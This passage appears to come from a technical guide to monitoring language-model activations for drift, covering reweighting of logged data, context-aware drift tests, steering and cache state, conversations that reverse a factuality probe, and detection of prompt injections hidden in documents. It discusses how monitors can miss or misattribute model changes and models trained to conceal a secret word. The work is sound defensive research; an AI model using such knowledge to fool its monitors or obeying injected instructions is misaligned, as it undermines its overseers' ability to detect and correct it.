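Two other results suggest that the text contributed a lot. Oracles trained on copies with other secret words named the word in 71% of cases from cooperative hints but only 4% from fixed replies, which would be expected if any oracle can use written clues. The oracle trained on the original model almost never named the word when users tried to extract it from strict copies, which refused more than 90% of the time. The copies wrote those refusals themselves, so generated text did not help when it contained no clues. However, training the copies to refuse may also have suppressed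 the word internally.

Bersia and Gaintseva also subtracted the original model's average activation from each copy's. With fixed replies, this difference comes only from the model reading them. With hints, each model wrote and read its own text, so the difference is a total effect. For the cooperative copies, the difference averaged about 30 in length with hints and 21 with fixed replies.

When they converted these differences into rankings of the model's 151,936 tokens, the secret word ranked between 4 and 965 with hints, but between 138 and about 97,700 with fixed replies. Fine-tuning thus produced a large shift on fixed text, but that shift was much harder to connect with the secret word. The information can still be present when the rank is poor. The oracle named "book" in 98% of cases, even though "book" had the worst rank with fixed replies.

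A simple classifier did even better on the fixed replies, identifying which secret word a copy had, or whether it was the original model, with 100% accuracy. This confirms that the activations differed, but the training and test examples came from the same copies, so the classifier may have learned to recognise each copy rather than its secret word.

### Drift on prompts and features in replies

Some studies measure a change on prompts and then use replies to interpret it. Du and colleagues followed a small Qwen model through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using 13 saved checkpoints up to step 600. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints. It describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then froze the autoencoder, so each feature had the same direction at every checkpoint. A feature's drift is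 its average value at the final checkpoint minus its average value at the start.

Du and colleagues measured drift at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Differences between replies therefore cannot explain the change they reported, which was gradual and concentrated in late layers. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output.

The conclusion that the drift was small also rests on measurements at the end of the prompt, but it is less secure. One feature at layer 27 drifted by 0.47 in a comparison of training runs. The comparison of layers used separately trained autoencoders, which may explain the discrepancy. A small drift at the end of the prompt also does not rule out a larger one during the reply.

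To interpret the features, Du and colleagues examined the generated tokens on which each was most active. Features that had grown responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas, while those that had shrunk responded to connecting phrases and to the objects and units in the problems. Du and colleagues concluded that a short period of reinforcement learning amplifies formatting more than problem content.

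This conclusion assumes that a feature has the same meaning inside a reply as at the last prompt token, where the autoencoder's training data came from. It also relies partly on how often each feature is active across generated tokens, which depends on what the model writes. If a later checkpoint writes more line breaks, a line-break feature will be active more often even if its response to each line break is unchanged.

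In a separate steering experiment, Du and colleagues added the directions of the amplified features to the original model's activations. The share of replies in the required answer format rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after reinforcement learning, so these features clearly influence formatting. The engineer would have to run both models on the same solutions to find out whether the trained model also responds differently to text that is already formatted.

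Another of their findings is harder to interpret without such a test. A set of features involved in arithmetic stayed active throughout the trained model's replies but faded during the original model's. Du and colleagues suggest that the trained model sustains a computation that the original model does not. But each model's input included its own reply, and if the original model's replies drifted away from arithmetic, the features would have faded for that reason alone. Removing the features lowered the trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36% to 24%, which shows that they matter for arithmetic but not why they faded in the original model.

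### Reading text the model would not have written

One drawback of teacher forcing is that a model may have to process a reply it would almost never write. For example, an engineer might feed a reply that complies with a harmful request to a model that refuses such requests. The resulting activations are correct for that text, but they may not resemble any that the model produces in deployment. The problem may persist at later tokens in the reply, because their activations also depend on the unlikely opening.

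Suppose a feature is 0 when a model reads its own replies and 1 when it reads the other model's. The monitor records 0 before and after the update. The update appears to raise the feature by 1 if the old replies are held fixed, and to lower it by 1 if the new replies are. An engineer who tested only one set would report a large effect that never occurs in deployment. Averaging over both sets gives the correct answer of zero here, but only because the two apparent changes are equal in size. The full calculation also gives an interaction of −2, which would alert the engineer to the problem.

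The engineer can check how unlikely a text is for each reader by comparing the probabilities that the models assign to its tokens. *WavAlign* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue models, does this for replies written by a fine-tuned model. For each token y_t it calculates

Δ_t = log p_fine-tuned(y_t) − log p_base(y_t)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply. A large positive value means that the token is much less likely under the base model. If the fine-tuned model samples the replies from its own probabilities, Δ_t will be positive on average. It will be negative on average if the base model writes them. The result therefore depends on the writer, even though both models read the same tokens.

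Nadaf guarded against this when measuring whether fine-tuning made misaligned answers more probable relative to aligned ones, by taking both kinds of answer from the same three fine-tuned models. If the original model had written the aligned answers, a change in writing style could have looked like a change in alignment.

It is unclear how much unrepresentative text distorts activations in practice. Bauer and colleagues replaced the web text in part of an oracle's training data with text written by the subject model. They expected this to help, but the oracle's score on their benchmark rose only from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. This suggests using other text can do only modest harm. But the evidence is indirect, because they changed the oracle's training data and not the text on which they compared two models.

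An engineer can avoid unlikely text by using only the part of each reply before the two models first choose different tokens. Both models would have written that part, so neither reads anything unusual. If the models agree on 98% of tokens, the shared part averages about 49 tokens, if the replies are long enough. But this method discards everything after the first disagreement, which is where the update had the most influence on the text.

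## Reweighting logged data when prompts cannot be rerun

Replaying traffic requires the old model and the raw prompts, and an engineer may lack either. The provider may have withdrawn the old version, or privacy rules may have forced the operator to delete prompts after a few days. Often there is still a log in which each record holds an activation and a short description of the input, such as its type, length and language. The engineer can then estimate a hybrid cell by weighting the old records so that their mix of descriptions resembles the new month's.

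### Weights from two input mixes

The missing cell is the old model's average activation on the new inputs:

m(old, new) = Σ p_new(x) f_old(x)

The log contains the old model's activations only for inputs that arrived with the old frequencies, p_old. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_old(x) gives

m(old, new) = Σ p_old(x) × [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × f_old(x)

This is an average over the old inputs in which each one counts p_new(x)/p_old(x) times. The ratio is the importance weight, w(x).

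In the chat and code example, chat fell from 75% of traffic to 50%, so each old chat record gets a weight of 0.50/0.75 = 2/3. Code rose from 25% to 50%, so each old code record gets a weight of 2. The weighted average is

0.75 × (2/3) × 0.2 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.50

The monitor recorded 0.35 in the old month and 0.70 in the new one. The change in the mix accounts for 0.15 of the increase, and the change in the model accounts for the remaining 0.20. Weighting the new records back to the old mix, with 3/2 for chat and 1/2 for code, turns 0.70 into 0.45. This gives the value for the other hybrid cell, the new model on the old mix, so the engineer can separate the interaction without rerunning any prompts.

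Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) introduced this weighting for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Survey statisticians already used a similar method. Shimodaira showed that in large samples this ratio is the best weight when the fitted statistical model has the wrong form, and that equal weights are best when the form is right.

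Both parts of that result apply to activations. An overall average predicts the same activation for every prompt, which is wrong whenever chat and code differ, so the average needs weights. The engineer can skip the weights if a regression correctly predicts the old model's activation from the description. The engineer fits the regression to the old records and averages its predictions over the new descriptions. With only two tags, the regression predicts 0.2 for chat and 0.8 for code, and the average is again 0.50.

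Because the log holds a description c instead of the full input x, the engineer can only calculate w(c). Weighting and regression then both assume that, for any given description, the old model would have responded the same way on average to this month's prompts as it did to last month's, which the log cannot confirm.

### A classifier that tells the months apart

With two tags, the engineer can count how often each one occurs. With twenty descriptors, most combinations occur once or never, and counting fails. The usual solution is to pool the records from both months and train a classifier to predict from the description whether a record is new. Let e(c) be the probability it gives. By Bayes' rule,

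w(c) = (n_old / n_new) × e(c) / (1 − e(c))

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of records from each month.

With 1,000 records from each month, the pool contains 750 code records, of which 500 are new, so e(code) = 2/3 and the weight is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. It also contains 1,250 chat records, of which 500 are new, so e(chat) = 0.4 and the weight is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. If the engineer had kept 4,000 new records, e(code) would be 2,000/2,250 and the odds would be 8. Multiplying by 1,000/4,000 would correct for the larger sample, which would otherwise look like a change in traffic, and bring the weight back to 2.

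The probabilities have to be accurate, which is stricter than putting most records in the right month. A classifier that memorises its training records will give each old record a probability near 1 of being old, and the weights will be far too small or depend on quirks of individual records. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids this by cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others. Logistic regression is less prone to memorising. As *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) points out, it gives the right ratio when both months' descriptions come from the same exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve. The classifier also needs the right features. For example, two bell curves of different widths require the square of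 the descriptor as well as the descriptor itself.

Even a good classifier leaves some error in the weights, and a confidence interval that ignores it will be too narrow. Feng and colleagues warn that inserting machine-learned predictions or weights directly into a formula generally doesn't allow valid intervals, because the learned quantities approach their true values too slowly. They use corrected estimators for their own decomposition. For an average activation, a standard correction combines the regression g(c) with the weights:

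m(old, new) ≈ average of g(c) over new records + average of w(c) × (h − g(c)) over old records

The first term is the regression's estimate, and the second uses the old records to correct its errors. If the regression is right, its errors average to zero, so mistakes in the weights do little harm. If the weights are right, the second term removes the regression's bias. The combination doesn't help when the descriptions omit something important, because then both the regression and the weights can be wrong.

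### How many records the weights leave

Unequal weights make an average less precise, because a few records have more influence on it. The effective sample size measures the loss:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the example, the 750 chat records each have a weight of 2/3 and the 250 code records each have a weight of 2. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,333, so the ESS is 750. If the new mix were 5% chat and 95% code, the weights would be 1/15 and 3.8, and the ESS would fall to 277 because nearly all of the estimate would come from the 250 code records.

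If the activation's standard deviation is s within each kind of prompt, the standard error of the weighted average is about s/√ESS. For s = 0.3, this standard error is 0.011 with the 50/50 mix and 0.018 with the 5/95 mix. Both are small compared with a model effect of 0.20.

More detailed descriptions can greatly reduce the ESS. Suppose a numerical descriptor, such as the logarithm of prompt length, is normally distributed in both months and only its mean changes, rising by μ standard deviations. In a large sample, the ESS is about e^(−μ²) times the number of records. A rise of one standard deviation reduces the ESS to 37% of the number of records, and a rise of two reduces it to 2%. For independent descriptors these fractions multiply, so twenty descriptors that each shift by half a standard deviation leave e^(−5), or about 7 of every 1,000 records. Adding descriptors makes it more plausible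 that prompts with the same description are alike, but leaves less data for comparing them.

The weight in this bell-curve case has no upper limit because it keeps growing with prompt length. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly. An unbounded ratio also makes the calculated ESS unreliable, because the records that should carry the largest weights are rare, and a sample without them gives a misleadingly high ESS.

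Many analysts cap large weights, which makes the average steadier but biased. If 2 of 1,000 old prompts were in Korean and 10% of new prompts are, each Korean record has a weight of 50 and the ESS is 172. A cap of 10 raises the ESS to 837, but it also reduces Korean prompts to about 2% of the weighted average instead of 10%. Any difference in how the old model responds to Korean then counts for about a fifth of what it should.

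Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, prove an error bound that includes both problems for conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of answers that contain the right one with a stated probability. One term in the bound grows with the mismatch that remains between the weighted old inputs and the new ones, and another is proportional to 1/√ESS. Their method searches for weights, each below a fixed cap, that make the old sample resemble the new one as closely as possible, without estimating the ratio. In tests on predicting molecular properties, it reduced the gap between stated and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

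### A kind of prompt with no old counterpart

Weights can't help if a kind of prompt is entirely new. Imagine that the operator adds support for spreadsheets during the month of the update, and the new traffic is 40% chat, 40% code and 20% spreadsheets. The updated model averages 0.2 on chat, 1.2 on code and 0.7 on spreadsheets, so the monitor again records 0.70. The old log has no spreadsheet records to weight. If a is the average the old model would have given them, the hybrid cell is

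m(old, new) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2a = 0.40 + 0.2a

If the feature can take any value from 0 to 1.5, this cell lies between 0.40 and 0.70, and the model's contribution lies between 0 and 0.30. More records of chat and code wouldn't narrow that range.

Software will often return a single number anyway. It gives the old chat and code records weights of 0.40/0.75 and 0.40/0.25, rescales the weights to average 1, and reports 0.50. This implicitly assumes that the old model would have responded to spreadsheets as it did to the average of the other prompts. The ESS doesn't reveal the problem, because it is still 750. The average weight before rescaling is a better check. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.8 because a fifth of the new traffic has no counterpart in the old log.

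The engineer can report the comparison for only the kinds of prompt that appear in both samples. On an even mix of chat and code, the old model averages 0.50 and the new one 0.70, so the model effect is 0.20 on four fifths of current traffic. When it is less clear which inputs to keep, a method by Laghuvarapu and colleagues can make the choice automatically. It chooses the weights and the new inputs to keep at the same time, subject to a minimum share of inputs kept, and tends to drop those that the old sample represents poorly. Its guarantee covers only the inputs it keeps.

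The overlap condition also depends on which hybrid cell the engineer wants to estimate. Estimating the old model on new inputs requires every new kind of prompt to occur in the old log. Estimating the new model on old inputs requires every old kind of prompt to occur in the new log, which is still true when spreadsheets appear only in the new log. The engineer gives the spreadsheet records a weight of zero, weights the new chat and code records to a 75/25 mix, and gets 0.45. The model effect on last month's inputs is therefore 0.10, as before. The engineer can't separate the input effect from the interaction, because that requires data from the old model on spreadsheets.

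### Testing whether the mix explains the shift

A weighted average can miss a change in the shape of a distribution. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) developed a test that compares whole distributions while allowing the mix of inputs to change. In their example, a camera system is trained on images from day and night. It would be useless to raise an alarm because a batch from one night differs from the full training set, but an owl in a daytime batch should trigger one.

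Each record in the method has a statistic s, a context c and a label for its period. For activation monitoring, s would be the activation and c the description of the prompt. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of s given c is the same in both periods for every context that occurs in the new period, though how often each context occurs may change. If the context captures everything about the input that affects the activation, rejecting this hypothesis implies that the model changed.

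The test measures differences with a kernel, which is a score for how similar two values are. A common choice is

k(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)² / 2σ²)

The similarity between two values equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The ordinary statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the average similarity among old records, plus the average among new records, minus twice the average between the two groups. It is zero when the distributions match. If the mix in the chat and code example went from 75/25 to 50/50 without a model update, this statistic would be about 0.08 with σ = 0.4, and the ordinary test would detect drift.

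Cobb and Van Looveren instead calculate the discrepancy at one context at a time. They set aside a quarter of the new contexts, calculate a discrepancy for each one by giving most weight to pairs of records whose contexts are similar to it, and average the results. If the context is a simple tag, the method compares chat with chat and code with code, then averages the two discrepancies, weighted by the new mix. A change in the mix alone gives zero. The update that moves code from 0.8 to 1.2 gives 0 for chat and 0.79 for code, for an average of 0.39.

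Sampling noise will keep the statistic above zero even when nothing has changed, so we need to estimate how large a value chance could produce. We can do this by repeatedly giving every record a new period label at random and recalculating the statistic. The probability of labelling a record "new" depends on its context c. It is the propensity score, P(new period | c), the same e(c) that the classifier estimated for the weights. In the example, this probability is 2/3 for code records and 0.4 for chat records, so each relabelled new group has about 500 of each, like the real one. An ordinary permutation test would be wrong here because it shuffles labels regardless of context, which gives both groups the same mix of contexts when the real mixes differ. The p-value is the share of relabelled datasets with a larger statistic than the real data.

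The test requires only weak overlap: contexts in the new period must also be possible in the old one. Old contexts may be missing from the new period, as daylight is from a batch collected in one night, so the test averages over new contexts only. When Cobb and Van Looveren averaged over contexts from both periods, the test gave far too many or too few alarms at its stated thresholds.

### How well the test worked

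The first check was calibration, meaning that when only the context changes, the test's false-alarm rate matches the rate it was set to allow, whether that is 5% or any other value. The score is the largest gap between the allowed and actual false-alarm rates, from 0 to 1. In 100 runs, a perfectly calibrated test would usually score between 0.046 and 0.146 by chance.

They compared their test with the ordinary MMD test and with subsampling, which discards old records until the remaining contexts resemble the new ones and then applies the ordinary test. In the chat and code example, subsampling would keep every code record and a third of the chat records, for a total of 500 of the 1,000, compared with an ESS of 750 for weighting.

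| Change in context, with nothing else changed | Context-aware test | Subsampling | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a numerical context halves | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Proportions of two clusters change | 0.09–0.15 | 0.28–0.38 | not reported |
| Photographs from one predicted class instead of six | 0.08 | 0.89 | not reported |

The ordinary test fails because it correctly detects a change the operator wants to ignore. Subsampling did well with a single numerical context but badly with the photographs, where it had to estimate the density of contexts in six dimensions. Some of that failure may come from the kernel density estimates that Cobb and Van Looveren used for subsampling. They used a classifier for their own test, and subsampling might have done better with one too.

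For the photographs, they used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They grouped part of it into six broad classes, trained a network to recognise them, and used its six predicted probabilities as the context. To test whether the method could detect real change, they kept the mix of predictions the same but replaced the subclasses within some of the broad classes, as if one set of dog breeds had replaced another. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that a test gives stronger evidence of drift in a run with such a change than in a run without one.

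| Records per period | Broad classes changed | Context-aware test | Subsampling | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 128 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With 1,024 records, the context-aware test was much better than the ordinary test at detecting a change confined to one class. It compares each image mainly with others that received similar predictions, while the ordinary test also compares images from different classes, which adds noise. With 128 records, no test detected that change reliably, and the ordinary test did slightly better than the context-aware one.

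This pattern is encouraging for activation monitoring, since fine-tuning often affects some kinds of prompt more than others. But in all of these experiments, the data changed between the two periods while the network stayed the same. The test also gives only a p-value, so an engineer who wants to know how much of a 0.35 rise came from the model still needs the weighted average.

### Which descriptions are safe to use

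The ImageNet experiment used the network's own predictions as the context. Cobb and Van Looveren recommend this for operators who will accept a model predicting some labels more often, as long as the inputs behind each prediction look the same. This is sensible when the model is fixed, but it can completely hide a change in the model.

The earlier fine-tuned model that treats a third of chat prompts as code is such a case. If the tags come from that model's own predictions, the weights are 2/3 for chat and 2 for code, the weighted old average is 0.50, and the estimated model effect is zero. The context-aware test also detects no change, because each tag still has the same activation as before. If the tags are independent of the model, every weight is 1, and the whole rise from 0.35 to 0.50 is attributed to the model.

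Clustering creates the same problem. In their two-cluster experiment, Cobb and Van Looveren used each record's probability of belonging to one of the clusters as the context, and they calculated that probability from the same values they then tested. If this method were applied to activations, it would label each prompt by the activations the model produced for it.

Reply length, the user's rating and everything the user writes afterwards also depend partly on the model, though less obviously. In a conversation of several turns, the first message is the safest basis for the weights. Even so, the mix of first messages can change because of an update, for example if programmers hear that the new version writes better code and start using it. Weighting by prompt type still isolates the model's effect at a fixed mix of prompts, but it counts the programmers' arrival as an input change even though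 the update caused it.

A description can also be independent of the model and still be a bad choice. Timestamps and software version numbers identify the period perfectly, so the classifier gives every record a probability of 0 or 1 and no overlap remains. A variable that differs between the months but has no effect on the activations, such as browser type, reduces the ESS without removing any bias. The useful variables are those that affect the activations and that the operator recorded the same way in both months.

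### What coarse labels miss

Some systems already record such labels. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses in an office-software assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Staff can't read the users' queries, so a language model inside the protected environment describes each query with 17 labels, including the user's intent, the subject, the formality of the wording and the type of document requested. Software adds four more that it can measure directly: character count, word count, language and the types of any attached files.

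Microsoft uses the labels to compare live traffic with test sets and to generate artificial queries with a similar mix. An engineer could also store the labels with the activations and use them to calculate weights. The labelling model would have to be separate from the monitored one, and the label definitions would have to stay the same. Levit and colleagues revised theirs substantially, removing some labels, merging others and rewriting the instructions. If such a revision fell between the two months, the engineer would see a change in inputs that never happened. Nobody could relabel the old queries, because they would have been deleted.

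To find weaknesses in the labels, the Microsoft team had a model write queries from a set of labels, then labelled those queries in a separate step. The second step recovered common emotions but often labelled rarer ones, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as "neutral". It also often labelled queries with minimal constraints as having moderate ones. These mismatches could come from the generating step as easily as from the labelling step, so they don't give the error rate on real queries. But if the labeller does merge rare categories with common ones, the weights can't correct for a change in how often the rare ones occur.

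Even accurate labels leave out many features of a query. Levit and colleagues gave a language model 100 human queries and 100 artificial ones from a set designed to represent the production mix of labels. Without hints, the model identified the source of 54% of them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When told to look for signs of artificial text, such as overly polished grammar, it reached 65%. Its success on artificial queries rose from 16% to 39%, while its success on human queries barely changed. Levit and colleagues name typos, switches between languages and unstated context as surface marks of the human queries. None of the 21 labels covers typos or unstated context, and a network's activations could respond to both.

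The labels' largest omission may be the contents of attached documents. The labels record that a user attached a spreadsheet or a PDF, but not what was in it, and Levit and colleagues leave these contents to future work. When a short question accompanies a long report, most of the tokens the network processes come from the report. If users switched from attaching invoices to attaching medical records, every label could stay the same.

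The estimated model effect includes any such unrecorded change. In the running example, the reweighting used the old model's average on last month's code, 0.8, for this month's code. Suppose that the old model averaged 0.7 on Python and 1.1 on database queries, and that three quarters of last month's code was Python. If only a quarter of this month's code is Python, the old model would have averaged 1.0 on it. The correct value for the hybrid cell is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.60 instead of 0.50, and the model effect is 0.10 instead of 0.20. Half of the reported effect came from a change in the mix of languages, which the tag "code" doesn't record. An unrecorded change in the opposite direction could hide a real model effect. Feng and colleagues note a similar ambiguity when a prediction model performs worse in a new setting, because an apparent change in the relation between inputs and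 outcomes may reflect a predictive variable that nobody recorded.

The engineer can sometimes bound the error using what is known about the old model. If Python and database queries are the only kinds of code, a shift between them could raise the old model's average on code to at most 1.1. The hybrid cell would then be at most 0.65, so at least 0.05 of the rise to 0.70 must come from the update.

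As another check, the engineer can apply the weights to the two months before the update. If the same model served both months, the true model effect is zero. An estimate of 0.01 would suggest that the labels capture most of what matters in ordinary month-to-month changes, while an estimate of 0.08 would cast doubt on much of the 0.20. The check would miss a new kind of change that arrived with the update, such as users attaching different documents because the new version can read them.

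If only the prompts are missing and both models are still available, the engineer can instead generate artificial queries with this month's mix of labels. Running the same queries through both models prevents unrecorded differences in the prompts from creating a false model effect. The result describes only the artificial queries, though, so it would miss an update that mainly changed how the model handles typos if those queries contain none.

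## Changes of internal state while the weights stay fixed

The same message can produce different activations even when the weights are fixed, because activations also depend on what the network carries over from earlier. For example, "Is that true?" can produce different activations at the start of a conversation than after twenty turns. A log that describes only the latest message omits this carried-over state.

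### What a deployed model carries over

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, conversation history persists in the attention cache. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which let later tokens use information from that token. The serving software keeps these vectors to avoid recomputing them at every step. Some other architectures instead have a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that each new token updates.

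Many chat products also have a memory, where the software saves notes from earlier conversations and pastes them into later ones. Finally, an operator can add a steering vector while the model runs. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) gives the usual form, H ← H + αv, where H holds the activations at one layer, v is a direction of length 1 and α sets the strength. The software can add the vector at every token or only at some.

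Some interventions act only on certain inputs. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, identify a direction v that separates a model's default assistant manner from other characters it can play. Their "activation capping" keeps the component along v from falling below a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 2, an activation with a component of 3 along v is unchanged, while one with a component of 1.2 is raised to 2. The weights stay fixed, but the monitor would record a shift whose size depends on how often the inputs produce components below τ.

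An engineer can rebuild the cache from a log of every token the network processed. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that keys and values are fixed functions of the weights and the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. Without outside intervention, the residual stream depends only on the tokens and weights. In the paper's tests, six small models each generated 30 tokens with and without the cache, and the text was identical. Replaying the log from the first token also rebuilds a recurrent state, if the state starts from the same initial values. If the software inserted memory notes, the log must include their text as inserted, because the notes may have changed since.

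Rounding limits how exact the rebuilt state is. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached and recomputed runs of three models on mathematics problems. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two runs always produced different text, but the differences disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. The outputs were up to 128 tokens long, so rounding had more chances to change a word than in the 30-token test. An engineer who wants activations can keep the text from diverging by teacher-forcing the logged tokens, which leaves only numerical noise.

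Other state isn't recorded in the transcript. For example, some servers save memory by discarding old cache entries, so replaying the whole transcript would give the network more context than it had in the live session. When Qasim and colleagues tested five ways of discarding entries, only 5% to 28% of the generated tokens matched those from a full cache. An accurate replay would have to discard the same entries at the same points.

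A temporary steering vector is harder to detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept, such as death or music, while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then switched the steering off and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without the injection. When the prompt explained how a model might detect an injection, the average probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. When the prompt left out the explanation, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. However, the concept vectors also moved answers to questions about common misconceptions by up to 25.8 percentage points.

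The effect was stronger in intermediate layers than in the final output, so the injection had changed activations at unsteered tokens. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) objects that this persistence does not show that the model recognises the injection. A monitor would detect the shift whether or not the model did. Rerunning the transcript without the vector would produce a clean cache and remove the effect, but recomputing the cache from residual vectors saved at every layer would preserve the effect, because the steering had altered those vectors.

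### Conversations that reverse a factuality probe

A large change can also come from history that the log records completely. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a model's activations can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model, they wrote generic yes/no questions about basic science or the model's identity, and others about the topic of a particular conversation. They appended "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's answer to each question and recorded the activation at that word.

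Lampinen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the generic questions and found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. But this first probe's scores reversed when the prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and included two reversed answers, so the probe may have detected which answer the model was expected to give rather than which was true. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and used the new direction, unchanged, throughout the main experiments.

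With φ for the probe's score, their measure is

margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

summed over the questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual answer −2, the question adds 4. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it adds −2.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was an earlier published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed positive and roughly steady, while the margin for questions on the topic of each conversation became negative. Lampinen and colleagues plot the margins without listing their values, but they do list how often the model answered correctly:

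| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

These figures measure answers, not activations, but they changed in the same direction as the margins. Some generic information was lost, since accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell by more than a quarter after the chakras conversation. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness one because people disagree about which answers to questions about a model's experiences are factual.

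The reversal appeared at every layer where the probe reliably detected factuality, starting about a third of the way through the network. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Qwen3 14B showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so it had no reliable baseline for the longer test. The evidence from full conversations therefore comes from one model family and a small number of scripts.

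An operator who saw a factuality probe reverse might suspect a silent update, but in these experiments the weights never changed.

### Why a replayed script is enough

Gemma had written neither conversation, so the replayed tokens and the unchanged weights were enough to produce the reversal, without a weight update, a stored memory or anything left over from generating the replies. When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, the activations changed in a similar way.

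A replay can show that the conversation history is sufficient to cause the reversal, but not that it is necessary, since a steering vector might have the same effect. Nor does a replay identify which part of the history matters, though other scripts help with that. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than the conversations. After the chakras conversation, one extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back, though it stayed negative. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations follow the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it "believes". The quick swings support that reading, but the experiments don't establish the mechanism.

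The history raises the same boundary question as the system prompt. It counts as input or as state depending on where the analyst says the input ends:

h = f(history + question; weights)

h = f(question; weights, state left by the history)

In the first line, a longer history changes the input but not the function. In the second, the input is the same question as before, but the state has changed. Both lines give the same h, so measuring h can't determine which one to use.

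The choice still affects the conclusions of a monitoring report. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 on early turns and 0.8 on late turns, whatever the latest message is. If late turns grow from 25% to 50% of traffic, the overall average rises from 0.35 to 0.50, as it did when more programmers arrived. An analyst who classifies only the latest messages will find the same mix as before and may conclude that the model changed. Logging complete token sequences would show that conversations have become longer. If the analyst treats the complete sequence as the input, they can reserve "state change" for things the tokens don't determine, such as discarded cache entries and steering vectors.

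### Activations before and after a document

Task drift is a change within a single context. A user asks a model to summarise a web page, for example, and the page contains an instruction to do something else. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, detect this by subtracting the activation for the user's task alone from the activation for the task plus the document:

delta = h(task + document) − h(task)

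They placed both inputs in a template that ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and recorded the activation at the last token.

The subtraction holds the weights, the template and the user's task fixed. It cancels any vector that an update or a steering intervention adds equally to both activations, since (h₂ + v) − (h₁ + v) = h₂ − h₁. An update that changes how the network responds to documents still affects the difference, and Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether their detector still works after fine-tuning.

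The delta between a feature's activation after the task and its activation after the document reflects all of the document's properties, including its length, topic, style and any instruction. Suppose the activation is 0.3 after the task, 0.5 after a harmless document and 0.9 after one with a hidden instruction. The deltas are 0.2 and 0.6, so even the harmless document shifts the activation. Isolating the instruction's effect requires comparing documents that are otherwise alike.

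Abdelnabi and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of delta. In all six models they tested, the best layers gave an AUC of about 0.99 or higher. Because inserting an instruction makes a text longer, they included test documents of several paragraphs to check that the probes weren't just measuring length. The probes still detected injected questions that were on the same subject as the document.

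In the most demanding control, both documents contained the same question, as an instruction in one and as part of the prose in the other ("you may be wondering"). In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, the AUC was 0.62 and 0.58 at two early layers but at least 0.989 at the three later layers tested. The later layers therefore distinguish an instruction from a mention of the same question.

A large delta does not show that the model will obey instructions in the document. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a network to measure distances between the activations before and after the document, and these distances were similar for instructions the model followed and instructions it ignored. The distance also depends on the task. When Mixtral 8x7B summarised chat logs full of requests, stronger warnings to ignore those requests reduced the average distance from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as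 for harmless documents. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the activations capture the meaning of a new task or structural features of the text.

### Testing a live session

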